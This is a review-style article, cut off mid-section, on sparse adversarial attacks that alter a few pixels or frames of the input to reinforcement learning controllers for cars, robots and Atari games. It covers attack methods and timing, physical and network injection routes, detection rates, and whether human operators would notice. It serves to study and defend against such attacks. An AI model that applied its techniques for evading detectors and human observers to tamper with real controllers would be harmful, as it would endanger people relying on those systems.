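# Detecting adversarial attacks that change only a few pixels or frames in safety-critical reinforcement learning

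## What is a restrictive attack, and what counts as detecting one?

A restrictive attack on a reinforcement learning system is an attempt to make the system fail by altering only a few pixels of an input image, a few frames of an input video, or both. Reinforcement learning trains a controller by trial and error, using a numerical score instead of worked examples. Researchers have tried it on cars, robots, power grids and the treatment of intensive care patients, where a wrong action can injure people. The 2019 paper that set out this kind of attack said such small changes would be hard to notice, but it didn't test this. How hard they are to notice depends a good deal on who or what is looking for them.

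### Observation, policy, action, reward

Kendall, Hawke and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Drive in a Day*, used reinforcement learning to teach a small two-seat electric car to follow its lane along 250 metres of road. At each step the car's computer receives an *observation*, which consists of an image from a single forward-facing camera on the roof, the current speed and the steering angle. The *policy*, here a small neural network, turns the observation into an *action*, here a steering angle and a target speed. The car moves, the camera takes a new image, and the process repeats.

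During training there is a fourth element, the *reward*, a number that scores each step. Kendall and colleagues used forward speed, and ended the episode (one run, from start to stop) when the car broke a traffic rule. On the real road, that meant the moment when the safety driver had to take over. Training adjusts the policy to make the expected sum of rewards as large as possible:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t} \gamma^{t} r_t\Big]$$

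Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, and $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The *return* is the total reward from one episode. For this car, a high return roughly means a long drive without an infraction.

*Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* (Schott, Delas and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the field, notes that the reward function is used only during training. A self-driving car on the road therefore has no running reward that someone could monitor for a sudden drop. Its policy chooses actions from observations, which are its only information about the road. An attacker who can alter those observations can change where the car goes without touching the steering, the road or the network.

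Much of the research on such attacks uses Atari video games instead of cars. In the usual set-up, software shrinks each screen image to 84 × 84 grey pixels, each with a brightness from 0 (black) to 255 (white). It then gives the policy the last four images as a stack, because a single image can't show which way a ball is moving. Papers often call this stack the *state*.

### Few is not the same as faint

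A *perturbation* is the change that an attacker makes to an observation. If the clean observation is a list of numbers $x$, the policy receives $x + \delta$, and $\delta$ is the perturbation. There are two common ways to say how big it is:

$$\|\delta\|_0 = \text{the number of entries where } \delta_i \neq 0, \qquad \|\delta\|_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i|$$

The first, L0, counts how many values changed. The second, L-infinity, is the largest single change. (For colour images, Croce and Hein (2019), in *Sparse and Imperceivable Adversarial Attacks*, count a pixel once if any of its three colour values changes.)

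The L0 norm, which counts changed pixels, and the L-infinity norm, which measures the largest change to any pixel, can rank the same two perturbations in opposite orders. Turning one pixel of an 84 × 84 frame from black to white alters about 0.01% of its 7,056 pixels, which is the smallest possible change by L0. But that pixel changes by 255 grey levels, which is the largest possible change by L-infinity. Tekgul and Marchal (2021), in *Real-time Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies*, ruined the play of Atari policies with perturbations that could change every pixel, but none by more than 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about two and a half grey levels out of 255. A perturbation like the first is called *sparse*, and one like the second is called *dense*.

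Croce and Hein show how visible sparse attacks can be, using photographs and an image classifier rather than reinforcement learning. In their example, an attack that altered 0.04% of the pixels left marks they call "clearly visible", because an attack that minimises L0 can give each chosen pixel a colour quite unlike its neighbours'. They then altered 2.7% of the pixels, nearly seventy times as many, and report that the result was imperceptible. This second attack limited each pixel's change according to how much the image already varies around it, which rules out changes in clear sky or along straight horizontal and vertical edges. An attack can therefore be both sparse and faint, but the attacker has to impose faintness as a separate constraint. That constraint reduces the success rate, which was 50–70% against standard classifiers, lower than for the commonly used attacks.

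### The claim of 2019

Early attacks on trained policies were dense. Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, showed that policies for Atari games were vulnerable to small changes across the whole image. Lin, Hong and colleagues (2017), in *Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, pointed out that attacks are more effective at some moments than at others, so an attacker who strikes at every step wastes most of the effort.

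In *Minimalistic Attacks*, Qu, Sun and colleagues (2019) imposed three restrictions at once to study how limited an attack can be and still succeed.

- Query-only access. The attacker can't look inside the network. They can submit an input and read off the probability that the policy gives to each action. A genetic algorithm (a search that keeps the best candidates, recombines them and mutates them) then hunts for a perturbation that changes the preferred action, with up to 400 trials for each frame.
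- Few pixels. The attacker alters between one and ten pixels in a frame.
- Few frames. The attacker strikes only when the policy puts most of its probability on one action. The measure is the entropy of the action probabilities, $-\sum_i p_i \log p_i / \log m$ for $m$ possible actions, which is 1 when all actions are equally likely and close to 0 when one action dominates. In Pong it is low when the ball is near the paddle, which is also when a wrong move costs a point.

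Qu and colleagues found that altering one pixel per attacked frame was enough to more than halve the scores in Breakout. They mention the treatment of sepsis and HIV as areas where reinforcement learning might one day choose the drugs, and they call attacks this limited "practically imperceptible". In their view, this makes people much less likely to notice the tampering and correct it. They later add that an attack on selected frames is "less likely to be detected by the defender".

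This claim needs testing. Qu and colleagues present it only as plausible, and they did not show tampered frames to viewers or run a detector.

It also conflates being imperceptible with being statistically undetectable. An attack is *imperceptible* if a person looking at the screen doesn't notice it. It is *statistically detectable* if attacked and clean data differ enough for some test to tell them apart better than chance, and software can run such a test on differences that no person would see. Other researchers distinguish between human and automated detection. Tekgul and Marchal require their attacker to evade both anomaly detectors and human observation, and *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes stealth as evading human observers or monitoring systems.

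The three restrictions also don't all bear on the conclusion. Query-only access limits what the attacker knows, but a tampered frame looks the same however the attacker found it, and hundreds of queries per frame might well leave traces of their own. (Queries aren't strictly necessary, either. *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* (2026) describes an attacker who has only recordings of the task done safely and never queries the victim policy while preparing the attack.) The limit on pixels restricts only how many pixels change (L0). The search may set a chosen pixel to any brightness from 0 to 255, and it stops as soon as the action flips, whether the change is faint or glaring. The limit on frames is therefore the most natural support for the claim, since a person who glances at the screen now and then will probably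 miss six bad frames out of several hundred.

### Where the attacker acts

A camera image passes through several hands before it reaches the policy, and an attacker can interfere at any of them.

The first is the scene itself. Qu and colleagues give the example of a sticker on a stop sign, and Croce and Hein mention dirt on a windshield. Altering the scene requires no access to the vehicle's electronics, but the attacker gives up most of the control that defines a restrictive attack. A sticker covers more pixels as the car approaches, and it stays in view for as many frames as the sign does.

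An attacker can also target the camera's sensor. In *Signal Injection Attacks against CCD Image Sensors*, Köhler, Baker and Martinovic (2021) used electromagnetic emissions to alter the image inside a camera from outside, down to the brightness of individual pixels, and demonstrated the effect on automatic barcode scanning. This comes close to a physical one-pixel attack. CCD sensors are still common in scientific and industrial cameras, but the cheaper CMOS type is now more widespread and, according to *Rainbow Artifacts from Electromagnetic Signal Injection Attacks on Image Sensors* (2025), generally more resistant to such precise control. Attacks on CMOS sensors typically leave visible artifacts, most often purple stripes.

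An attacker can also tamper with the data link between the camera and the computer. *STOP! Camera Spoofing via the in-Vehicle IP Network* (2024) presents a working tool that injects false images over the network cable between a car's camera and its driver-assistance computer. The tool briefly halts the camera with one of the camera's own control commands, sends packets that make up a false frame, and restarts the camera. A stealthier version inserts only a horizontal stripe and doesn't interrupt the stream. The connection between the image sensor and image processor inside a device is no safer. *Signing Right Away* (2025) describes adapters on general sale that turn any video player's output into a signal the device accepts as coming from its own camera.

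Finally, an attacker can alter the input through software. *Adversarial Perturbations Against Real-Time Video Classification Systems* (2018) lists malware on the receiving computer as an alternative to intercepting the stream, and *Fast Object Removal Attacks on Safety-Critical Video-based Perception Systems* (2026) similarly assumes an intruder on the device or in the stream, before any perception software has run. An attacker can also change the data after preprocessing, when the images are already small, grey and stacked. In *CopyCAT*, Hussenot, Geist and Pietquin (2019) distinguish altering the newest observation from altering the stack, which requires writing into the system's memory of earlier frames. They consider such access too strong an assumption for realistic settings. Tekgul and Marchal argue that an attacker who can rewrite the memory doesn't need clever perturbations and can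 simply wreck it.

This objection applies to Qu and colleagues, whose formulas add the perturbation to the state after resizing. An Atari screen has 210 × 160 pixels, so each pixel in the resized 84 × 84 frame combines nearly five of the original ones, and the ratio would be far higher for a modern camera. Still, the objection doesn't rule out the threat. A saboteur with write access who wants a crash to look like an accident has good reason to change very little, because extensive changes to memory are easy to find afterwards.

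Where the attacker changes the input also affects how long the evidence lasts. A frame altered at the camera stays in a four-frame stack for four consecutive decisions, but a change written directly into the stack can disappear after one. A check on the camera's output would miss changes made in the stack.

### What there is to detect

Suppose an attacker changes one pixel just as the car enters a bend. The policy steers left when it should have steered right, and two seconds later the car is in the oncoming lane. A *monitor* (software that watches inputs, actions or outcomes and raises an alarm) could detect three different events here: the changed pixel, the wrong steering and the car being in the oncoming lane.

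One target of detection is the tampered input. Schott and colleagues use "adversarial detection" to mean finding modified observations and removing them. They add that the approach suits systems that can skip a frame without having to act on it. A car in a bend can skip frames only for a limited time.

A detector can also look for unusual actions. Tekgul and Marchal built one that monitors how the policy distributes its choices among the available actions. Such a detector needs a measure of the difference between two probability distributions, such as the KL divergence. However, the wrong action often looks ordinary. In an example from Qu and colleagues, changing one pixel makes the policy move left instead of right in Breakout, where moving left is common. The move is wrong only because of where the ball is, and a monitor with no other source of information has to read the ball's position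 from the same altered frame.

The third is the harm, such as a crossed lane marking, a lost ball, or a patient who gets worse. In *WMAttack* (2026), the attack leaves the environment and its rules unchanged, so it can lower the return only by changing observations and, through them, actions. Harm is therefore the last of the three to appear, and it is also the hardest to dismiss. The safety driver in Kendall and colleagues' car could detect harm, or harm about to happen, without knowing anything about adversarial pixels.

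An altered input, an odd action and a crash don't always occur together. Schott and colleagues observe that an altered frame has no effect on the rest of the episode if the policy still chooses the same action. An input monitor that flags such a frame is working correctly, though an operator might well consider the alert a nuisance. Low sun on a wet road can cause an odd action and a crash without any attack. A published figure for "attacks detected" therefore means little unless the reader knows which of these events the detector was looking for.

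### Rates and delay

The *detection rate* is the share of attacks that raise an alarm, and the *false-positive rate* is the share of clean cases that raise one. Neither is informative without the other, since a monitor that always raises an alarm detects every attack. Most monitors compute a suspicion score and compare it with a threshold. Lowering the threshold increases both rates.

Neither definition specifies whether a case is a frame or an episode. If an attacker alters five frames of a 500-frame episode, and a monitor flags four of them and ten of the 495 clean frames, its detection rate by frame is 80% and its false-positive rate is about 2%. Counted by episode, the monitor caught the attack, so its detection rate is 100%. But at 2% per frame, it would also flag about ten frames in a typical episode without an attack, so its false-positive rate by episode would be close to 100% too.

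A detection rate is also specific to the attacks used to measure it. An *adaptive attacker* knows about the detector and looks for perturbations it will miss, so a rate measured on attackers who didn't know about the detector is weak evidence of how well it would detect an adaptive one.

*Detection delay* is the time from the first tampered input to the alarm. If a monitor needs one second of video to decide, a car at 50 km/h travels another 14 metres before the alarm, and an attack on a handful of frames may already be over.

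## How much harm can a few pixels or frames do?

Short attacks can do real damage in simulation, so a slow alarm matters. Qu and colleagues altered one pixel in an average of six frames per game of Atari Breakout, and the score of one fully trained policy fell from 224 to 13.7. That result depends heavily on when the altered frames occur, and researchers had begun to study timing two years earlier.

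### Choosing the moment

Lin and colleagues called their 2017 method a strategically timed attack. As Tekgul and colleagues describe it, the attacker interferes only in critical states, where the policy strongly prefers one action to the rest. A strong preference usually means the choice of action matters, as when the ball in Pong is close to the paddle.

Kos and Song (2017), in *Delving into Adversarial Attacks on Deep Policies*, tested how much timing is worth. Their policy played Pong from images of 42 × 42 grey pixels. The perturbation was dense and extremely faint, with a limit of 0.001 on the change to any pixel. (If pixel values ran from 0 to 1, as is usual, that is a quarter of one grey level. An ordinary image file can't store such a change, so the attacker would have to act after preprocessing.)

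They first altered every tenth frame, about 125 per game, which did little harm. Then they altered a frame only when the *value function*, a running estimate of the return still to come, was above a threshold. In Pong, this estimate is high when the policy is close to winning a point. The policy did far worse under this second attack, which altered about 120 frames per game.

The attacks altered almost the same number of frames, and by almost the same amount, so the difference must come from timing. The comparison covers one game and one training method, and Kos and Song present the scores as graphs without summary statistics. Still, their comparison is clearer evidence about timing than the 2019 study, because Qu and colleagues never compared well-timed attacks with badly timed ones.

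Kos and Song also tried computing a new perturbation every tenth frame and reusing it for the next nine. This worked as well as computing a new one for every frame. The attack still alters every frame, so it isn't sparse, but it shows that a perturbation made for one frame often keeps working on the frames just after it.

### The experiments of 2019

Both 2017 attacks changed the whole image and needed access to the network's internals. Qu and colleagues changed only part of the image and didn't need this access. They tested 24 policies, one for each pairing of six games (Pong, Breakout, Space Invaders, Seaquest, Qbert and BeamRider) with four training algorithms (DQN, PPO, A2C and ACKTR), and averaged their results over 30 runs. DQN estimates the return of each action and takes the one with the highest estimate. The other algorithms train a network that outputs a probability for each action.

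To attack a frame, the attacker has to find a pixel and a new brightness that change the policy's choice. Let $o$ be the action that the policy prefers on the clean input $s$, and let $\pi(s+\delta)_j$ be the probability that it gives to action $j$ after the change $\delta$. Qu and colleagues score each candidate change by

$$\tilde{D} = \max_{j \neq o} \pi(s+\delta)_j - \pi(s+\delta)_o$$

The score is the probability of the best rival action minus that of the original action. Suppose the policy gives "right" a probability of 70% and "left" 20%, so the score is −0.5. If changing one pixel moves these probabilities to 35% and 45%, the score becomes +0.1 and the paddle goes left, assuming the policy always takes its most probable action. Earlier attacks tried to maximise the distance between the two sets of probabilities, but that distance can grow while the same action remains the most probable.

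The attacker can compute this score from the policy's outputs alone. An 84 × 84 image with 256 grey levels allows about 1.8 million one-pixel changes, and the genetic algorithm tries at most 400 of them per frame. It does better than blind guessing, but pixels that flip a decision can't be very rare if 400 trials are often enough. Qu and colleagues don't report how often the search succeeded. In a side experiment on four randomly chosen frames from each game, the search sometimes failed when it began from random candidates. It was much faster when it began from the change that had worked on the previous attacked frame, and in some cases that change worked again without further search.

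The attack targeted only frames where the normalized entropy of the action probabilities fell below a set threshold. Entropy is low when one action dominates. With four actions, probabilities of 97%, 1%, 1% and 1% give an entropy of about 0.12, and probabilities of 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% give about 0.92. A low threshold therefore restricts the attack to frames where the policy strongly favors one action, while a threshold of 1 includes practically every frame.

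| Game and policy | Pixels per attacked frame | Frames attacked | Effect on score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout, all four algorithms | 1 | all with below-average entropy | falls by more than half |
| Qbert, DQN | 2 | all with below-average entropy | 10,000 to 0 |
| Breakout, PPO, A2C and ACKTR | 4 | entropy below a threshold of just over 0.3 | falls to 0 |
| Qbert, PPO | 4 | entropy below a threshold of just over 0.6 | 14,000 to 2,000 |
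| Breakout, DQN | 1 | 6 on average | 224 to 13.7 |
| Breakout, PPO | 1 | 27 | "significant" decline, no figure given |

In most of the games, changing four pixels per attacked frame was enough to ruin the policies almost completely. A policy that played better when not attacked wasn't necessarily more resistant to attack. In Space Invaders, A2C started with a higher score than DQN, but its score fell faster as the number of changed pixels rose.

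The one-pixel attacks on all four Breakout policies and the two-pixel attacks on Qbert altered more than a handful of frames. Their threshold was the average entropy, so the attacker altered every frame on which the policy was more confident than usual. Lower thresholds reduce the number of attacked frames. In the four-pixel runs, a threshold below 0.2 meant fewer than 50 attacked frames in Breakout and fewer than 100 in BeamRider.

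Only the last two rows of the table combine a single pixel with few frames, and both are from Breakout. Qu and colleagues say that other games showed similar trends, but they give no figures. The six-frame result comes from DQN, which doesn't produce probabilities, so its entropy is somewhat artificial. Qu and colleagues converted DQN's return estimates with a softmax (a function that turns any list of numbers into probabilities). They suspect this conversion is why a given threshold selects far fewer frames for DQN than for the other algorithms, such as PPO, where the same setting selected 27.

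The "1% of frames" in their abstract is six frames divided by 535, which they call the average number of total frames. They don't say whether that average comes from attacked games. Attacked games are shorter because lost lives end them early, so six frames could be an even smaller share of an unattacked game.

Qu and colleagues measured only scores, frame counts and search speed, so their study is evidence that the attacks do harm, but it didn't test whether anyone would have detected them.

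### Why so little is enough

Suppose the attacker changes one decision and leaves all the others alone. Write $V(s)$ for the return that the policy can expect from state $s$, and $Q(s,a)$ for the return if it takes action $a$ now and then carries on as usual. The expected cost of forcing action $a$ is

$$V(s) - Q(s,a)$$

In most frames of most games, a wrong move does close to zero harm because the policy can correct it at the next step. The harm is large in a few frames, such as when the ball in Breakout is about to pass the paddle and a wrong move loses a life that no later move can recover. Breakout gives the player five lives, so an attacker who wants to end the game early needs to cause about five well-timed errors. An attack that changes six frames is close to that minimum.

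An attacker who sees only the action probabilities can't compute how much return a wrong action would lose in a given frame, so attacks choose frames using a proxy. Lin and colleagues, and later Qu and colleagues, used the policy's confidence. Kos and Song used $V(s)$, which estimates how much return there is to lose. Both proxies can mislead. For example, a policy might be confident in a frame where the choice of action doesn't matter, and altering that frame gives a monitor another chance to detect the attack without doing any more harm. With a better estimate of the lost return, an attacker could probably do the same damage by altering fewer frames than the entropy rule selects.

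The attack works even on confident decisions, and a map made by Kos and Song helps to explain why. They started from a single Pong frame and changed it in two directions, one along the adversarial perturbation and the other random but at right angles to the first. At each point they recorded the action that the policy chose most often. The map was fragmented, so small steps could change the action completely, and it stayed fragmented after they merged actions that have the same effect on the paddle. One frame from one policy is weak evidence, but it suggests that a policy can be very confident in its action on one image and choose a different action on another image close by.

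### How long the error lasts

In Breakout, the damage outlasts the tampering because the agent cannot regain a lost life. Some newer agents can also carry an error forward in their memory. *ARB4WM* (Zhang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) tested four such agents. Each has a *world model*, a learned internal simulation of its surroundings, and keeps a compressed summary of what it has seen, which it updates with every new image. One misleading image can therefore affect the current action and, through the summary, later actions.

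Part of the study varied when the attack occurred in four simulated control tasks. The perturbations were dense, and the attacker had full access to the agent. The table shows the four agents' average score under random noise and under one of the five crafted attacks, which increases the mismatch between what the agent's memory predicts and what the current image implies. The score averages performance over several perturbation sizes, including zero, and perfect performance at every size would give a score of 1.

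| Frames attacked | Random noise | Crafted attack |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.89 | 0.55 |
| First half of the episode | 0.92 | 0.73 |
| Second half of the episode | 0.93 | 0.80 |
| Every second frame | 0.92 | 0.78 |
| Every fourth frame | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| Every sixth frame | 0.96 | 0.95 |

An attacker who can alter only half of the frames does the most harm by altering the first half. Zhang and colleagues think that early errors enter the agent's memory before it has settled into the task and keep influencing its decisions after the attack stops. That is plausible, but there could be a simpler cause, which is that a simulated robot that stumbles early has more of the episode left in which to score badly, whatever it remembers. The test can't separate the two explanations.

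The agents recovered when there were more clean frames between the altered ones. When the attacker altered only every fourth frame, the crafted attack did hardly more harm than noise. Attacks aimed at the agent's estimate of future reward did somewhat more harm at that spacing, but the effect was still mild, with scores of about 0.89 for two of the agents.

Timing may explain why the sparse attacks in ARB4WM did less harm than the attack that lost a Breakout game by changing 1% of its frames. The ARB4WM attacks followed a fixed schedule, like the attack on every tenth frame in Pong, regardless of what was happening in the task. They show that these agents recover well from badly timed sparse attacks, but a well-timed one could do much more harm. The tasks may also matter, because many in the benchmark, such as balancing a pole or reaching for a target, have few moments when a mistake is as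 final as missing a ball.

### Which values matter, and how many

Besides timing a small change well, an attacker can make it more harmful by concentrating it on the inputs that matter most. In *State-Aware Perturbation Optimization for Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Duan and colleagues (2025) begin with a simulated four-wheeled robot that has to reach a goal while avoiding hazards. When they spread a perturbation evenly over its sensor readings, the robot wandered a little but still reached the goal. When they put most of the same total perturbation into the readings from the front, it ran into hazards and never reached the goal.

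The STAR attack learns where to concentrate the perturbation. In tests on two simulated four-legged robots, Aliengo and ANYmal, whose policies read body position, joint angles and velocities instead of images, STAR cut the average reward by 33.9% on Aliengo and 45.4% on ANYmal. The best existing attack cut it by 28.4% and 38.2%, and random noise by about 1.5%. STAR's advantage over existing attacks is modest, and on Aliengo it is smaller than the typical variation between episodes.

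Those percentages understate the harm to ANYmal. Zhang and colleagues also counted falls per control step, at 100 steps per second. Without an attack, ANYmal fell in 0.025% of steps, or about once in 40 seconds. Under STAR it fell in 0.746% of steps, or about once in 1.3 seconds. The average reward per step dropped by less than half, because a robot about to fall over still earns reward for moving forward.

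STAR perturbs every reading at every time step, though it changes the less important ones by less, so it can't show how few values an attack needs to alter. But the maps of its perturbations do fit the idea of decisive moments. The changes concentrate on body orientation and the front legs, and they rise and fall in a regular rhythm that may match the robot's stride.

Tests on image classifiers, which name what is in a picture, give more precise measurements of how many pixels an attack needs. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) reports tests in which an attacker may set a fixed number of pixels to any colour. The usual measure is *robust accuracy*, the share of all test images that the classifier still labels correctly under attack.

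Changing five pixels in small images of 32 × 32 pixels reduced a standard classifier's robust accuracy to 6.0%, and changing ten reduced it to 0.1%. On larger photographs of 224 × 224 pixels, a standard classifier's robust accuracy was 17.2% with 20 pixels changed and 3.3% with 50, which is about 0.1% of the image. Training against dense, faint changes helped only a little on the small images. Five classifiers trained this way had robust accuracy between 3.1% and 8.5% when the attacker could change 20 pixels, compared with 34.8% and 58.0% for two classifiers trained specifically against sparse attacks.

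These figures also depend heavily on how good the attacker's search is, and a weak search can make a vulnerable system look fairly safe. With a limit of five pixels for every attack, the same standard classifier had a robust accuracy of 6.0% under the new attack, 23.5% under an older one and 61.1% under another.

The 2019 scores probably underestimate what one to ten pixels can do to those policies. Qu and colleagues had 400 trials per frame and no access to the network's gradients, while the classifier tests allowed up to 10,000 steps per image. But nobody can convert a classifier's robust accuracy into a number of crashes, because every image counts equally for a classifier, whereas most of the frames a policy sees hardly matter.

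### What games and simulators leave out

All of these results come from software that the researcher can pause, and the 2019 search relies on pausing it. Tekgul and colleagues point out that an attacker can't freeze or reset a real environment while trying out altered versions of the current input. At 60 frames a second, an attacker making 400 queries per frame has about 42 microseconds for each. Reusing a pixel that worked a moment earlier would reduce the number of queries, and Qu and colleagues see this as a possible route to real-time attacks but leave it to future work. Tekgul and colleagues made perturbations fast enough for real-time use by preparing them in advance, but these were dense, changing many pixels. Querying may also make an attack detectable, since attacking six frames can take up to 2,400 extra calls to the policy, which a log could record.

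A policy playing Breakout also has no emergency brake, second sensor or safety driver to back it up. The game's controls are abrupt, whereas a car has inertia. A steering command that lasts a tenth of a second barely moves a car on a straight road, and the policy has a chance to correct it at the next clean image. A car turning across oncoming traffic is closer to the Breakout paddle, because briefly hesitating or speeding up may cause a collision. Driving does have decisive moments, but we can't tell from the Atari results how many there are on an ordinary journey or how many frames an attacker would need to change at each one.

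STAR and ARB4WM test continuous control, on robots that have to balance and move smoothly, but their attacks spread over all of the sensor values or the whole image. Qu and colleagues limited both the pixels and the frames they changed, but only in games where the policy picks from a short list of moves. None of these studies tests an attack on a few pixels in a few well-chosen frames against a continuous controller. Zhang, Tan and colleagues describe their simulated tasks as a way to find failures before moving on to more realistic models or real equipment.

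Medicine, the safety-critical case that Qu and colleagues chose, can give an attacker more time than driving does. They note that time may pass between recording the input and acting on it. An attacker who could not finish a search between two video frames could easily finish it if the policy recommends a drug dose only once every few hours. However, an attack on pixels needs a policy that reads images, and Qu and colleagues were writing about medical systems they expected in the future.

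## Would a person watching notice?

A person supervising one of these systems would probably miss the altered pixels. The altered image may never appear on the operator's screen, and if it does, it lasts a fraction of a second, when the operator may be looking elsewhere. Eyesight matters less, because most people can see a single bright pixel on a dark background if it stays in view and they are looking for it. The operator is more likely to notice what the system does next, such as drifting out of its lane, but may not connect the mistake with an attack.

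### What is on the screen

Qu and colleagues alter only the shrunken frame that the policy receives, so someone watching the game sees the unaltered full-size colour picture. That picture would look normal no matter how many pixels the attacker changed, even if the attacker turned half of the policy's input white.

The same gap exists in any system that sends images to the operator and the policy by separate routes. An attacker who alters only the policy's copy leaves the operator's display clean, whereas a change made before the routes divide, for example inside the camera, reaches both. In a hospital, a doctor might study a scan at full resolution while the policy works from a smaller copy. The doctor could not detect a change to the smaller copy by examining the full-size scan, however carefully.

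An engineer could close this gap by giving the operator a panel that shows exactly what the policy receives. On a panel 15 cm wide, seen from 60 cm away, each pixel of an 84 × 84 frame would be 1.8 mm across. A person with normal eyesight can resolve details about a tenth that size, so an altered pixel would be big enough to see.

### How visible is one altered pixel?

It also has to be bright or dark enough to stand out. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *GreedyFool*, draw on vision research for a formula for the *just noticeable distortion*, the smallest change in brightness that a person can see. It depends on $L$, the highest brightness among the pixel and its eight neighbours, on a scale from 0 to 255:

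$$\text{JND}(L)=\begin{cases}17\left(1-\sqrt{L/127}\right)+3 & \text{if } L\le 127\\[4pt] \frac{3}{128}(L-127)+3 & \text{if } L>127\end{cases}$$

The threshold is 20 brightness levels on black, 3 on mid-grey and 6 on white. Qu and colleagues let their search pick any brightness, and on a black background a randomly chosen value would exceed the threshold more than nine times in ten. The dense perturbations of Tekgul and Marchal change no pixel by more than about two and a half levels, which is below the threshold on every background. However, the formula treats each pixel separately, so people might still see a pattern in thousands of tiny changes.

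Whether a person notices a change also depends on its surroundings. When Liu and colleagues changed a 3 × 3 patch of a photograph by 100 levels, the patch was easy to see in a smooth region but hard to make out in a textured one. Atari screens are mostly flat colour, so a changed pixel is easier to notice there than in a camera image of a hedge or a gravel road.

Liu and colleagues also showed 60 participants small photographs (32 × 32 pixels, enlarged on a screen) together with versions altered by one of three attacks, including a one-pixel attack. Participants had five seconds to score the difference from 0 (none) to 10 (complete). The one-pixel attack got the highest score in most of the ten image classes, and Liu and colleagues explain this by saying that "human eyes can easily detect perturbed pixels". *SparseFool* (2018), which presents another sparse attack, says instead that a one-pixel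 change "can be easily ignored", but that is an impression based on the paper's own images.

The 60-person test is better evidence, though it was much easier than an operator's job. Participants had the clean image for comparison, and the altered one stayed still. One pixel is also a larger share of a 32 × 32 image (0.1%) than of an 84 × 84 frame (0.014%). The scores rank the three attacks but don't measure what share of people would have noticed anything without the clean image.

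An attacker can also search for a single-pixel change that is hard to see. Liu and colleagues designed an attack that weighs each pixel's effect on the classifier against its visibility, and it got the lowest visibility score in every class. In eight of the ten examples they print, it changed only one pixel, in one case by 2 levels. The search tried 12,000 candidates and took about 38 seconds per image on an ordinary computer, which is too slow to use during a game or on a moving car. A policy that resists attack may also force the attacker to make more visible changes, since *Adversarial attacks hidden in plain sight* (2019) reports that visible artifacts appear when an attack has to work reliably against robust networks.

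People might also see an altered pixel and take it for part of the picture. *A general metric for identifying adversarial images* (2018) gives an example of two coarse images that differ by one pixel, where one looks like a 6 and the other like a 5. In a shrunken Breakout frame, the ball covers only a pixel or two, so a viewer could mistake an extra bright pixel for a ball.

Studies with human participants don't always test whether people notice tampering. *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* (2015) reports an online study in which 349 people viewed altered handwritten digits, nearly all of which were still recognisable. This helps show that the machine is wrong and the people are right, but it doesn't show that people missed the changes, because a digit can be easy to read and still look obviously altered.

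### Can people see an image that lasts 67 milliseconds?

Atari games run at 60 frames a second, and in the usual set-up the policy chooses an action every fourth frame, or 15 times a second. One altered observation therefore lasts about 67 milliseconds. The six altered observations in the Breakout attack last 0.4 seconds in total, in a game of about 36 seconds if each of its 535 frames is one decision.

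People can take in images shown for less than a tenth of a second. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, showed 38 people photographs for 63 milliseconds each (71 in some sessions). Each photograph was followed by 200 milliseconds of random high-contrast patterns, which cut short any further processing of the image. Participants then had to choose between two labels, such as cat and dog. Some photographs carried a dense perturbation designed to make neural networks choose the wrong label. Others carried the same perturbation upside down, which degrades the image about as much but hardly affects a network.

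People made more mistakes with the adversarial version than with the upside-down version. Accuracy was lower for 22 of the 35 people who judged cats and dogs, 16 of the 24 who judged spiders and snakes, and 23 of the 32 who judged broccoli and cabbage. In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, a follow-up by several of the same researchers, Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) put the increase in the error rate at 4 to 9 percentage points, apparently for the same group of people. So detail in an image can influence a viewer even when the image is shown for only a fifteenth of a second.

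Elsayed and colleagues deliberately made their perturbations large enough to notice, changing pixels across the whole image by up to 32 levels. They asked people what the images showed, but didn't ask whether anything looked wrong.

A pixel altered in one frame of a video would appear as a flicker, which on a still background is usually easier to notice than an altered pixel in a photograph. The flicker is harder to notice in a moving scene or in the many Atari games that already flicker. A viewer can also miss it completely by blinking, because a blink lasts longer than one frame. People can fail to notice even large changes that happen during a blink, a cut or a glance away, which psychologists call *change blindness*.

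The viewer also has to be looking near the change to notice it. Elsayed and colleagues note that human vision is sharp only in about the central five degrees. Their photographs spanned 14.2 degrees, so a viewer would see only about a tenth of the picture sharply at any moment. Someone watching the ball in Breakout may be looking at another part of the screen when the attacker's pixel lights up.

None of these studies showed people a video with a few altered frames, so they don't directly support the part of the 2019 claim that depends on timing. Researchers could easily test that part by adapting a survey from *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025), in which participants saw 50 still images, a fifth of them clean, and said whether each was perturbed. They could ask the same question about short clips with one to ten altered pixels in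 a handful of frames, and give some participants another task at the same time.

### Does the attack mislead the viewer too?

If an attack misled the operator in the same way as the policy, the operator would be a poor check. Veerabadran and colleagues tested this with faint perturbations and no time limit. In one experiment, 389 people saw two versions of the same photograph, each perturbed towards a different class, and chose which looked more like, for example, a cat. The photograph might show an omelette, so there was no correct answer.

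With changes of at most 2 levels, people's choices matched the perturbation on 52% of trials, where guessing would give 50%. For a neural network that the attackers hadn't used to make the images, the figure was 85.3%. The effect on people was statistically reliable and grew with the size of the perturbation, but across changes of 2 to 16 levels it averaged only 5 to 7 percentage points above chance in this experiment. Participants made few mistakes when asked only to say what a perturbed image showed.

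Even this small effect may depend on how the researchers set up the test. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* reports that agreement between people and networks dropped to near chance once the experimenters controlled for the choice of images and answer options. All of these experiments used still images and none used one-pixel changes, but they give little reason to think that an attack would fool the operator along with the policy, for example about where the ball is in Breakout.

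### An experiment with attacked controllers

In *Illusory Attacks*, Franzmeyer, McAleer and colleagues (2022) tested whether people could recognise an attack on a reinforcement learning policy from video. Ten graduate-level university students who didn't know the purpose of the study watched clips of two simple simulated systems, CartPole and Pendulum. In CartPole, the policy moves a cart to balance a pole, and in Pendulum, it drives a motor to hold a pendulum upright.

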